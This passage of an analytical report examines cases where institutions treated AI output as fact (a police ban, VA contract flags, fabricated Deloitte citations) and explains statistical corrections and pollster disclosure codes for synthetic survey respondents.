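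People were responsible for some of the other errors. The written report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, which the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The officer who spoke to them had thrown away the handwritten notes of the meeting. Neither the committee nor Cooke traces every false claim to either a model or a person, and doing so may now be impossible.

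Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police's assessment. The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims, yet its version made the visiting fans look more dangerous. This resembles the selection that Misra describes, except that the officers did not need to rewrite a prompt, only to accept output that fitted their view without checking it.

The documented harm is that false evidence reached a public body and that Parliament twice received wrong answers about its origin. The ban also damaged relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. The committee links that damage to the decision itself and to the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives, so it can't be attributed to Copilot alone. The force suspended the use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely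 determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). In August the police watchdog announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. One, a staff member, allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

### Contracts marked for cancellation

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, an AI model's reading of documents replaced facts that the government already had on record. In February 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, wrote a program for the review within two days of arriving. He had no experience in government or health care.

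ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, and had it extract details such as the total value. The model then judged whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without it, and flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

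The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database. "They are looking for information where it's easy to get", said Waldo Jaquith, who used to oversee technology contracts at the Treasury, "rather than where it's correct". Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

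The judgments were even less well founded than the values. In one case the model found no information about a contract and filled every field with "not found", but still flagged it for cancellation on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

Lavingia told ProPublica that one part of the prompt probably dated from a session in which a colleague had found an earlier version not "aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to past mistakes dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. This is about as close as the public record comes to the prompting that Misra describes. The user expected many of the contracts to be waste, and a prompt that people correct in only one direction will tend to confirm that expectation.

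Whether the list caused cancellations is less certain. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, among them one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research and one to analyse blood samples. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total and was reviewing all 76,000. If the cancellations had nothing to do with the flags, one would expect about

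600 × 2,000 / 76,000 ≈ 16

of the cancelled contracts to be on the list by chance. Two dozen is not much more than 16. It is a minimum, however, because the VA had not published a full list of what it cancelled. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations and found significant errors in the agency's own lists, as ProPublica reported. The true overlap could be much larger, and the calculation also assumes that Lavingia's program had gone through all the contracts.

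The VA says in its defence that its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each decision several times. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review. How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the review. VA employees told ProPublica that staff sometimes had only a few hours to justify a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both constraints date from before Lavingia's program, so they show the conditions in which its list arrived, not how staff treated the list. The department did not disown the tool, and its press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent".

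### References to books that nobody wrote

The output in the Australian case was smaller, and nobody had asked a model for evidence. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine a computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered its 237-page report in July 2025 for $290,000, according to Fortune (2025).

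In August a welfare academic told the *Australian Financial Review* that many of the references looked wrong. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the problems. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a writer on constitutional law, and gave a publisher, a year and page numbers for each. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, though the report cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams could not be traced. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The academic said that Deloitte had used this article, which was about excessive conditions on benefits, to support a point about software design. Fortune reported that the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

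In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained how this happened. At the end of the project, staff gave AI tools their list of sources and draft citations and told the tools to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

A model completes an incomplete reference with likely text. The most likely title for an author who actually wrote *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* is another one about the rule of law. The invented books were convincing because they closely resembled real ones.

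An invented citation is a false record that an observation exists. Readers assume that a cited book exists, that its author found or argued something, and that somebody has looked at the cited page. A model can produce a complete reference, including page numbers, to a book that doesn't exist, and readers will still count it as one more study supporting the argument. If a later report copies the reference, two documents will seem to confirm that the book exists.

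Citing a book that does not exist is in one respect worse than presenting a simulation as a poll, because the simulated percentage may turn out to be about right, while a nonexistent book can't support anything, however sensible its title.

On 2 September Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had "at no point" mentioned generative AI as the cause. The client had approved the use of a model to analyse computer code, but not for citations. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, and Fortune reports that the firm had to pay a partial refund. A new version with more than a dozen of the errors removed went online on 3 October, according to the news site Region. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

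Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings, and a department spokesperson told Accounting Times that the recommendations had not changed. This is plausible because the core of the work was comparing computer code with the law. But if the findings hold without the references, the references never supported them and made the report look better researched than it was. The demonstrated harm is the department's lost money and time and the damage to both parties' reputations. The released letters contain no indication that any welfare recipient lost a payment because of the invented references.

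In November 2025, Fortune reported on suspected AI-generated research in a second Deloitte report, prepared for a government in Canada.

### How common is the practice?

Announcements by vendors and their partners show that large organisations are at least trying out simulated respondents. Gallup and the pharmacy chain CVS have announced work with Simile, which simulates people's answers and decisions. The consulting firm EY has worked with Aaru, which also has McDonald's as a client and which investors have valued at $1 billion. The research companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing their own synthetic panels. Morris, who co-wrote Verasight's second study, describes several start-ups that sell what they call "AI polls", and Weatherby and Recht write that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere".

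None of this shows how widely simulations are used. A company on a client list may have run a single trial, or it may be using simulations to improve a questionnaire before it goes to real customers, or to set prices. These uses carry very different risks, and announcements seldom distinguish between them. Vendors also have an incentive to publicise new clients but not to announce that old ones have gone back to interviews. The valuation reflects investors' expectations for the business, which are only loosely related to how many decisions depend on it today.

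The evidence on whether users check the output is somewhat better, but it comes from academic research. Baumann and colleagues found that more than half of the methodological papers that recommended models for labelling text ignored validation. Labels are easier to check than simulated surveys, because a researcher can read a few hundred of the same texts. To check a simulated survey, the researcher has to find people and ask them, which is the expense the simulation was meant to avoid. Companies under time pressure probably don't check their simulations more often than methodologists check their labels, but the review did not cover companies.

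### Which mistakes come to light

The known cases are a skewed sample of actual cases. Two came to light because outsiders happened to know the subject. In Birmingham, Lord Mann recognised that a match had not taken place, and in Canberra, an academic recognised that a colleague's books did not exist. At the VA, a source gave reporters the code. The Axios simulation was the easiest to discover because its origin was one click away, but the story was still published without disclosing that origin.

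Most of these errors could also be proved, because people can check records to find out whether a match took place, whether a book exists or what a contract was worth. There is no such record for a simulated percentage, and residents couldn't tell from their own opinions that a figure for the whole city was wrong. The cases therefore overrepresent invented facts and probably underrepresent simulated opinions, which are harder to catch and would be the more serious problem if companies and governments came to rely on them.

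The largest gap in the documented cases is business decisions. Three of the four main cases involve public bodies, whose documents can be brought to light by parliamentary committees, inspectors and freedom-of-information laws. A company that drops a product because it did poorly with synthetic customers will normally publish neither the simulation nor the decision. The company itself may never find out that it was wrong, because an unlaunched product has no sales figures to compare with the simulation.

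Even a complete list of exposed mistakes would be a poor guide to how many were made, because nobody knows what share of each kind is detected. For example, if outsiders noticed half of all invented references in published government reports but only one in 200 misleading simulations inside companies, ten exposed cases of each would mean 20 invented references and 2,000 misleading simulations in total.

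The reported cases also leave out uses in which the output was accurate. Newspapers do not report that a simulated survey gave a company roughly the right answer, or that Copilot correctly told an officer when two teams last met. The cases show that institutions with experienced staff and formal review can mistake a model's output for a record of fact. Measuring how often that happens, and how often relying on the output does no damage, would require taking a random sample of reports and decisions and tracing each figure in them to its source.

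## Statistical corrections that use human data

An organisation that doubts a simulated figure can put the same question to some real people, measure how far the simulation was off, and correct for the error. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with the more common heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, often after improving the prompt or fine-tuning the model. The researchers then use the model's answers in a related setting without adjustment.

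Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as deciding which experiment to run next. They consider it unsuitable for confirmatory research, which tests a stated hypothesis, because a good match in one setting doesn't limit the error in another. In a 2025 blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, one of these researchers also warns that success on some tasks is not enough evidence to expect success on related ones. A review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants found only one that had tested the model on new scenarios.

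Exploratory use also carries a risk of false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite further results from Cui and colleagues' replication of psychology experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which ten work. At those rates, about eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would pass a simulated test, so an idea that passed would be no more likely to work than one picked at random. Both rates are the highest among the models tested, and some of the non-significant effects may be real but small. Still, statistical significance in a simulation looks like a poor filter, and ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect is probably safer.

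### Conditions for using a model's answers

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out what a researcher needs before relying on a model's output. The requirements differ for prediction and estimation.

In a prediction problem, a researcher forecasts an outcome from text, such as a share price from news headlines. The results are valid only if there is no leakage, meaning that the model was not trained on the test data. Researchers can ensure this by using a model with fixed, public parameters and testing it only on documents that appeared after its training. Ludwig and colleagues found signs that models had been trained on datasets that economists commonly use, so leakage is a practical problem.

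In an estimation problem, the researcher wants to measure a quantity, such as the share of residents who support the $9 charge or the difference in support between drivers and cyclists. For these problems, Ludwig and colleagues require a validation sample, a small set of cases measured by the method the researcher would use for every case if the budget allowed. They treat simulating survey participants as an estimation problem, and conclude that simulated participants can "amplify – but not fully replace" a small sample of human answers.

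As with the drivers' and cyclists' comments, a validation sample is still needed when the accuracy score is high. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate gave estimates that were off by roughly 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could use the model's answers directly if they knew its errors would not change the final estimate. But they need human answers to the same question to find that out, and if they were already sure of it, they would have little need for the simulation.

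### Subtracting the average error

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions of all kinds, including protein structures. It combines a few trusted measurements with a large number of predictions. To estimate an average, the researcher needs

- *F*, the average synthetic answer in a large simulated sample
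- *ȳ*, the average answer from a random sample of people
- *f̄*, the average synthetic answer for those same people, which the model produces from their profiles without seeing what they said.

The corrected estimate is

*F* + (*ȳ* − *f̄*)

Suppose the city simulates a very large number of residents and finds 70% support for the charge. It also interviews 200 randomly chosen residents, and 45% of them support it. When the city simulates those 200 people, the model gives 68%. The model has overstated their support by 23 points, so the city takes 23 points off the 70%:

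0.70 + (0.45 − 0.68) = 0.47

The correction raises the interview result slightly, by two points from 45% support to 47%. The method uses the model only to guess how unusual the sample is. The simulated versions of the 200 interviewees support the charge slightly less than simulated residents in general do (68% compared with 70%), which suggests that the interviewers happened to reach a few too many opponents.

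The correction also removes most of the user's influence on the result, because rewriting the prompt to get a higher figure increases the measured error by about the same amount. If a different prompt had produced 50% support in the large sample, it would probably have produced about 48% for the 200 people, and the corrected estimate would still be 0.50 + (0.45 − 0.48) = 0.47.

This works only if the planner settles on the prompt before seeing the 200 answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only when the predictions are generated independently of the data used for inference. If the planner adjusts the prompt until it fits those 200 people, the measured error will be smaller than the error for everyone else. A planner who calculates corrected estimates from ten prompts and reports the most convenient one is also selecting results, although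 the ten estimates should differ far less than uncorrected ones would.

### How much precision the model adds

A poor model does not bias the corrected estimate, but it can make it less precise. For *n* people and *N* synthetic answers, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% margin of error as

1.96 × √[Var(*f* − *y*) / *n* + Var(*f*) / *N*]

where *y* is a person's own answer and *f* is the synthetic answer for that person. With a very large *N* the last term disappears, and what matters is how much the error *f* − *y* varies from person to person. If human and synthetic answers have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r*, then

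Var(*f* − *y*) = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

The interviews alone have variance σ², so the correction improves precision only if *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.2, roughly the average that Peng and colleagues measured for digital twins, the variance is 1.6σ². The 200 interviews plus an unlimited supply of synthetic answers then give only as much precision as 200 / 1.6 = 125 interviews, so the city would have done better to use its interviews without the model.

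Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight *w*:

*ȳ* + *w* × (*F* − *f̄*)

At *w* = 0 the estimate uses the interviews alone, and at *w* = 1 it is the full correction. The method picks the weight from the data, so that a model with little information about individuals gets a weight near zero. For an average, the most precise weight with a very large synthetic sample is *r* times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the synthetic one, or simply *r* if the two are equal. The effective sample size, meaning the number of human answers that would give the same precision, is then

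*n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Method | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 interviews alone | 200 people, ±6.9 points | 200 people, ±6.9 points |
| Full correction (*w* = 1) | 125 people, ±8.7 points | 250 people, ±6.2 points |
| Best weight (*w* = *r*) | 208 people, ±6.8 points | 312 people, ±5.5 points |

With the best weight, the estimate of support is 45.4% at a correlation of 0.2 and 46.2% at 0.6. In theory, the weighted estimate is essentially never worse than one from the interviews alone, but with a small sample the weight is only a rough estimate.

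Generating more synthetic answers helps only up to a point. With *N* of them, the effective sample size is

*n* / [1 − *r*² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)]

At a correlation of 0.6, the first 1,000 synthetic answers make the 200 interviews as precise as 286 interviews would be, and any number of further synthetic answers can add the equivalent of only about 26 more. Precision therefore always depends on how many people the city interviewed and how well the model predicts their individual answers.

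### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to social science experiments. It treats human participants as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". "Observations" is an unfortunate word for predictions, but the method does distinguish them from human answers, since only the human answers can determine the level of the estimate.

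The design also helps a researcher plan a budget. Suppose the city has $1,000, an interview costs $5 and a synthetic answer costs one cent, including the one needed for each person interviewed. The city could spend the whole budget on 200 interviews. If the correlation between synthetic and human answers is 0.6, it would do best to buy about 194 interviews and 2,800 extra synthetic answers, which together give as precise an estimate as 292 interviews alone. If the correlation is 0.2, the best mix is about 198 interviews and 800 extra synthetic answers, which give the same precision as 205 interviews. In both cases nearly all the money still goes to interviews, and the savings are much smaller than vendors of synthetic respondents advertise.

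For an experiment, the researcher applies the correction to the difference between the groups. The city could show half its interviewees a plain description of the charge and the other half a version that promises new buses, and have the model predict each person's answer to the version they saw. Van Loon and Kanopka study such designs in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, where predictions are extra measurements within a randomised experiment and do not replace participants. They have released free software for the calculations, described in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

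Measured gains in effective sample size have been modest so far. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues started with 100 human answers in each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%. In the formula for an average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and predicted answers.

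Better models may raise these figures, but there is a limit to how predictable people are. Hullman and colleagues point out that the same person often answers the same question differently at different times, and that many people's views on one issue are a poor guide to their views on another. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on data from 650 people, and its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with people's actual answers. At that level, combining the predictions with 200 interviews would give at most the precision of 218 interviews.

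Corrections save almost nothing on interviews, but they can save a city most of the cost of coding text, because the text itself largely determines the right label. Suppose staff code 500 public comments by hand, a model labels another 20,000, and its labels correlate with the staff's at 0.9. The corrected estimate is then about as precise as one based on 2,400 hand-coded comments. Ludwig and colleagues also found that adding corrected model labels could make estimates substantially more precise than using the validation sample alone.

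### How many people a model is worth

Prediction-powered inference requires human answers to the question being studied. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses the case where people have answered similar questions but not that one. Its method gives the number of synthetic answers to generate so that the usual confidence interval is about as wide as the model's real error requires.

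Too many synthetic answers make the interval too narrow, as in Hou and Wang's calculation, but too few make it too wide to be useful. In an example with true support of 40% and a long-run model average of 60%, the best number of synthetic answers is between six and 18. Users cannot calculate this number for a new question because they do not know the true value.

Huang and colleagues therefore learn the number from a bank of past questions. For each question, they simulate many answers and form an interval from the first *k*, widened by a fixed factor *C*. They then count how often the human average falls outside the interval, and choose the largest *k* at which this happens for no more than 2.5% of the questions, provided every smaller *k* also passes. The target is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages are estimates. When an interval misses the true value, sampling error moves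 the human average back towards the interval about half the time, so the count may include only half of the misses. Dividing the chosen *k* by *C* gives the number of people the model is worth.

They compare the model to a call centre with a fixed number of real people hidden inside, where each call is answered by one of them chosen at random. Someone who keeps calling will eventually learn exactly what those people think, but nothing about anybody else.

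For 385 opinion questions from Pew's panel, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. For 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, no model was worth more than about 20 pupils. By the textbook formula, a yes-or-no poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a poll of 20 has a margin of about 22 points. These models are now old, and newer ones may be worth more. But Pew publishes its results, so the models may have done better on the opinion questions because the results were in their training data.

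The figure of 58 describes the model's performance across a whole set of questions. Because the intervals have to contain the true value for 95% of those questions, a few large errors can lower the figure, and the model may be much more accurate on a typical question. The figure also applies only to one combination of model and prompt. It differs from the effective sample size in a mixed-subjects design, which depends on how well the model predicts individuals. A model could predict averages well but individuals poorly, and it would then be useful when there are no interviews but add little to them.

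### Setting the trust parameter

Misra's λ, which sets how much a synthetic answer counts in the foundation prior, is riskier than the weight *w* because it can bias the estimate. The weight multiplies the difference between two synthetic averages, so an error they share cancels out and no value of *w* introduces bias. But λ multiplies the synthetic evidence directly, so a higher λ pulls the estimate towards the model's answer even if that answer is wrong. Misra suggests averaging over many people's prompts, lowering λ as a precaution, or choosing λ by how well it fits human data.

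To average over prompts, the user calculates the foundation prior for each prompt *q* and combines them:

average prior = ∫ ρ(θ | *q*, λ) *h*(*q*) d*q*

Here *h*(*q*) is how common each prompt *q* would be among people who might reasonably have asked the question. The city could estimate it by having 20 colleagues each write a prompt, preferably before any of them sees a result.

The planner's four earlier prompts gave 45%, 52%, 61% and 69%. If each produced 1,000 answers, then with λ = 0.05 and the same weak starting belief as before, a single prompt gives a prior with a standard deviation of about 7 points, equivalent to 54 imaginary answers. The average of the four priors has a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of about 11 points, equivalent to only about 21 imaginary answers. Averaging counts disagreement between prompts as uncertainty, which the planner could previously hide by reporting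 only the favourite prompt. But it cannot remove an error that all the prompts share.

A planner who has run only one prompt can get a similarly wide prior by lowering λ to about 0.02. Misra justifies this by noting that another sensible analyst might have written a different prompt and received different data. A stricter option is to count all the synthetic answers together as one person, and to raise that number only as trust in the model grows. In O'Hagan and Ročková's skin-disease test, giving the synthetic data the weight of one patient worked best.

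Choosing λ by fit means picking the value that makes the human data most probable:

*m*(λ) = ∫ *L*(*D*ᵣ | θ) ρ(θ | *D*ₛ, λ) dθ

where *D*ᵣ is the human data and *D*ₛ the synthetic data. In the earlier worked example, 700 of 1,000 synthetic answers supported the charge, compared with 20 of 50 residents. The best fit is then at a λ of about 0.0005, so that all 1,000 synthetic answers count as roughly half a person, and the estimate stays at 41%. The interviews contradict the model, and the method responds by almost ignoring it.

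The method can give synthetic answers too much weight when they agree with the human sample. If 35 of the 50 residents had supported the charge, matching the synthetic answers at exactly 70%, the fit would keep improving as λ rose to 1 and beyond. Such agreement can easily be luck. If true support were 60%, more than a fifth of samples of 50 would contain between 33 and 38 supporters, which is close enough to 70% to have the same effect. The city would then treat 1,000 synthetic answers as 1,000 residents or more, based on 50 interviews.

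Misra therefore says that users need to "shave" λ or limit it to reasonable values, so that free synthetic answers cannot outweigh the human data. The fitting procedure cannot determine this limit, which depends on a judgment about what synthetic data are.

Past questions may be a better basis for capping λ than the 50 interviews. If a model is worth about 58 people on similar questions, then λ for 1,000 synthetic answers should be no higher than 58 / 1,000, or about 0.06. Huang and colleagues do not propose this use of their figure, and the cap would not be safe on its own. With λ = 0.058, the planner's estimate would be 56%, although only 40% of the residents interviewed supported the charge. The 30-point gap between the model and the interviews is more than three standard errors, even if the model is worth 58 people. This is a strong sign that the model is unusually wrong about this question,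 so the planner should rely on the interviews.

### Correcting the output before it becomes a prior

Lowering λ or its equivalent weakens a biased prior but does not remove its bias. In *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, Choi and O'Hagan propose correcting the synthetic data before using it to build the prior, and they call the result a rectified AI prior. Their method extends the approach of O'Hagan and Ročková, in which a prior centred on the model's output is given the weight of a chosen number of real cases.

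Researchers can use quantile mapping to correct predictions of outcomes that are a single number. They take some cases with both a real and a predicted outcome, rank the real and predicted values separately, and replace each predicted value with the real value of the same rank. If the median prediction is 6 out of 10 and the median real rating is 4, a predicted 6 becomes a 4. The mapping keeps the model's ordering of the cases and corrects the overall level and spread of its predictions.

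The need for a correction is easiest to see for an average. Let γ be the weight of the prior relative to the real data, so that γ = 1 gives them equal weight. The prior then shifts the estimate by

γ / (1 + γ) × (average in the prior − true average)

If the model's answer is 70% and the true figure is 45%, a prior with γ = 1 moves the estimate 12.5 points away from the true figure. Collecting more real data does not reduce this error if the researcher keeps γ at 1, because the prior's weight grows with the amount of data.

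Choi and O'Hagan tested this on the activity of yeast genes, using samples of 250 to 1,000 real measurements and giving the prior equal weight. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time almost never did with the uncorrected prior, but came close to 90% with the corrected one. They found the same pattern when estimating the relationship between age and income from Californian census records. In both cases the corrected prior performed about as well as *PPI++*, so the added complexity had no obvious advantage for this kind of estimate.

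The correction improved prediction. Choi and O'Hagan repeated the skin-disease test with GPT-5.5, 58 patients with known diagnoses and 235 without. At its best setting, the uncorrected prior raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points compared with using the 58 diagnoses alone. The corrected prior raised it by up to 4.9 points, and it helped at every weight they tried, from a hundredth of the weight of the real patients to 64 times their weight. In practice, this means the user no longer has to find exactly the right weight for the prior.

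None of these tests used simulated respondents. For the city's question, the gain might be very small, because the simplest way to correct a prior about an average is to move it to the average of the interview answers. The prior would then repeat the interview results, and counting it as additional evidence would make the result look too certain. Choi and O'Hagan reduce this problem by refitting the correction on many random resamples of the human data, so that the result reflects uncertainty about the correction. They also acknowledge that the right correction depends on the problem and may not be obvious to users.

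### Where the corrections fail

A correction measures the model's error among the people interviewed, so it can go wrong if they are unrepresentative. Suppose the model overstates support by 30 points among drivers and by 10 points among everyone else, and each group makes up half of the city. The average error is 20 points. If only a fifth of the people interviewed are drivers, the measured error is

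0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

and the corrected estimate is still 6 points too high. The city can repair this by weighting if it knows who drives, as pollsters do. Egami and colleagues' version of the method allows researchers to interview some groups more often than others, provided that they know each person's chance of selection. Guerdan and colleagues have developed a version for samples that are not random, such as volunteers recruited online, but it depends on getting at least one of two statistical models right. None of these methods can correct for a difference between respondents and non-respondents that nobody has recorded.

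The human answers must also come from the period in question, because a corrected estimate reflects changes in opinion only through new observations. A model with fixed parameters does not track a fall in support, so a correction measured before the fall misses all of it. New interviews would capture the fall, because the human average *ȳ* always has full weight in the weighted formula.

The model's error on one question doesn't reliably predict its error on another. It may overstate support for a congestion charge by 23 points and understate support for cycle lanes. Huang and colleagues can offer a guarantee without new interviews because they assume that the new question is drawn at random from the same bank as the old ones. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. If the intervals always contained the true value for the 90% of questions that were familiar, but only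 half the time for the other 10%, they would still contain it 95% of the time overall. A question about a new policy could easily be in that 10%. The guarantee is also weaker than the target when the number of past questions is limited. With the 231 questions used in each run of the opinion test, a 95% target guarantees only about 86%, although the measured results were close to the target or better.

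Researchers can get a sounder guarantee by deciding in advance exactly which questions to cover. Hullman and colleagues describe how Manning and Horton do this. The city might list 60 versions of the charge, with different prices, hours and exemptions, and ask residents about 20 of them chosen at random. It could use ten of the 20 to find the best prompt and the other ten to measure the model's accuracy. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy across all 60 versions, even if the model has seen some of them in training. The estimate doesn't show which of the untested versions the model gets badly wrong.

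Correcting the citywide figure also does not correct the figures for separate groups. To do that, the city would have to measure the error within each group. If only 24 of its 200 interviewees are Black, the margin of error for that group is about 20 points, not counting any uncertainty the model adds. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the human sample to predict the error from people's characteristics, then subtracting the predicted error from each synthetic answer. This uses data from all the groups to correct each one, but the city would have to estimate more quantities from the same 200 people.

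Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the model's error would be just as happy using the human data alone. For opinion surveys, the answer will often be yes. At a correlation of 0.2, using the model saves the city eight interviews out of 208, or $40 at $5 each, and the profiles needed for the simulation can cost far more. A correction is more useful when human data are very expensive, when small gains in precision matter, as in some health research, or when the model is labelling text. A city that skips the human sample saves the full $1,000 but cannot know that its 70% estimate should have been about 47%.

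## Professional and official rules

Organisations can statistically correct simulated figures only if they interview some people. Otherwise, readers depend on what the producer tells them about the figures, and professional bodies have begun to write rules for this disclosure. The most specific rules so far come from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters.

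### The pollsters' code

AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and lists silicon responses and digital twins among the things that do not count as participants. Researchers must identify any AI-created cases in a "purported study of public opinion". They should not use "poll", "survey" or similar terms for data created through AI, because these words imply that the data come mainly from people.

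When researchers release results, they have to state

- whether the sample was random, opt-in, AI-generated or a mixture, and, if it was a mixture, that not all participants were human
- how they generated any AI responses
- the number of human responses from each source
- what AI did in collecting or processing the data, and at which steps people checked its output
- the limitations of the study, including those of any AI tools.

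They must make a reasonable effort to put this where readers can find it without following several links. In a fully synthetic study, the number of human responses is zero, which is probably the item on the list that readers are least likely to misread.

The rule on wording is less clear for data that combines people's answers with AI-generated ones. In a summary written before the vote, AAPOR (2026) said that "poll" should not describe "AI-generated data alone". The adopted text omits "alone" but still refers to people as the "primary source" of a poll's data. The Public Sentiment Institute could therefore probably keep calling its mixture of people and agents a poll, provided it told readers about the agents and how many people had answered. It would not have to publish the people's results separately, so readers could not separate them from the agents' results.

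AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, but only its members have pledged to do so. Journalists, think tanks and software companies have not. But if a client or sponsor publicly distorts a member's results, the code requires the member to correct the distortion in a forum as similar as possible to the original one.

The code does not require evidence that synthetic answers are accurate. A researcher has to report what validation took place, but may report that this information is unknown or unavailable.

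### Ranking uses by risk

Much of the new wording comes from an AAPOR task force with members from universities, polling organisations and technology companies. Its report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), ranks uses of AI largely by how easily an outsider can inspect the result. Anyone can read a questionnaire drafted by a model and object to a question, but readers have nothing to compare with answers supplied by a model. The task force considers these synthetic responses the riskiest of the core tasks it reviewed.

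The risk also depends on what the responses are for. Researchers can use them fairly safely to test a questionnaire before people see it. A city might discover, for example, that its questionnaire wrongly sends people without a car to a question about parking.

Filling in missing answers or estimating the views of small groups is riskier. Statisticians have long done this with explicit models, but nobody can inspect how a prompted language model extrapolates, and the risk grows when there are few real answers to constrain it. The task force is most worried about replacing respondents altogether. It avoids the term "synthetic sample" because the method is not a way of sampling. It suspects that simulations are least accurate for the people who cost most to reach. If so, errors are largest where simulation saves the most money, which would fit Ratto's results for minorities and people on low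 incomes.

The report's model statement for a fully synthetic study includes the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." That is good advice, but the statement begins with "500 synthetic responses", and many readers will mistake 500 for a sample size. Elsewhere the task force recommends against reporting the number of AI instances because it is a poor indicator of quality.

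The same statement meets the human oversight requirement by mentioning that researchers reviewed the model's specifications and the distribution of its output. Nobody in the example compares the output with human answers, although the statement links to earlier validation work. Rothschild and colleagues chose not to prescribe validation methods because suitable methods differ between tasks and will change. This is defensible in a first set of rules, but it means that a disclosure can be complete even when the reported figure is badly wrong.

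A second, voluntary list covers the prompts, model version, settings, dates of use and known biases, and the task force urges journals to make it compulsory. With these details, another researcher could try to repeat the run. But neither list covers prompts that a researcher tried and dropped, so the planner who reported only the 69% result could complete both truthfully without mentioning the three discarded results.

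### Market-research codes

Businesses are more likely to encounter the international code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association of research companies and professionals. The 2025 version (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) is mandatory for ESOMAR's members and for members of other associations that adopt it. India's Market Research Society adopted it in December 2025, according to Advanced Television's *MRSI adopts global ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code* (2025).

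Researchers who follow the ESOMAR code must tell the client when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how far people oversaw the work. The client can be a department in the researcher's own company, so a product team that shows its board 80% approval from simulated customers would have to explain where that figure came from. This is one of the few rules that apply to decisions a company never publishes, though ESOMAR can discipline only those who have joined it or a body that has adopted the code.

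The duty to the public is weaker. Researchers and clients must disclose synthetic data that played a "significant role", but the code does not define "significant", so publishers might disagree about whether agents making up 23% of a sample are significant. The code also has no rule about the word "poll", although it makes both the researcher and the client responsible for ensuring that published results are not misleading.

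In the United States, the Insights Association has its own code for market researchers. Melanie Courtright, a member of its standards committee, explains in *Code in Action* how it applies to synthetic data. Researchers should not present synthetic data as equivalent to human responses "without appropriate validation", and reports should make clear whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both.

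| | AAPOR | ICC/ESOMAR | Courtright, on the Insights Association's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of synthetic data | Whoever receives the results | The client always, the public if the role was significant | Buyers and other stakeholders |
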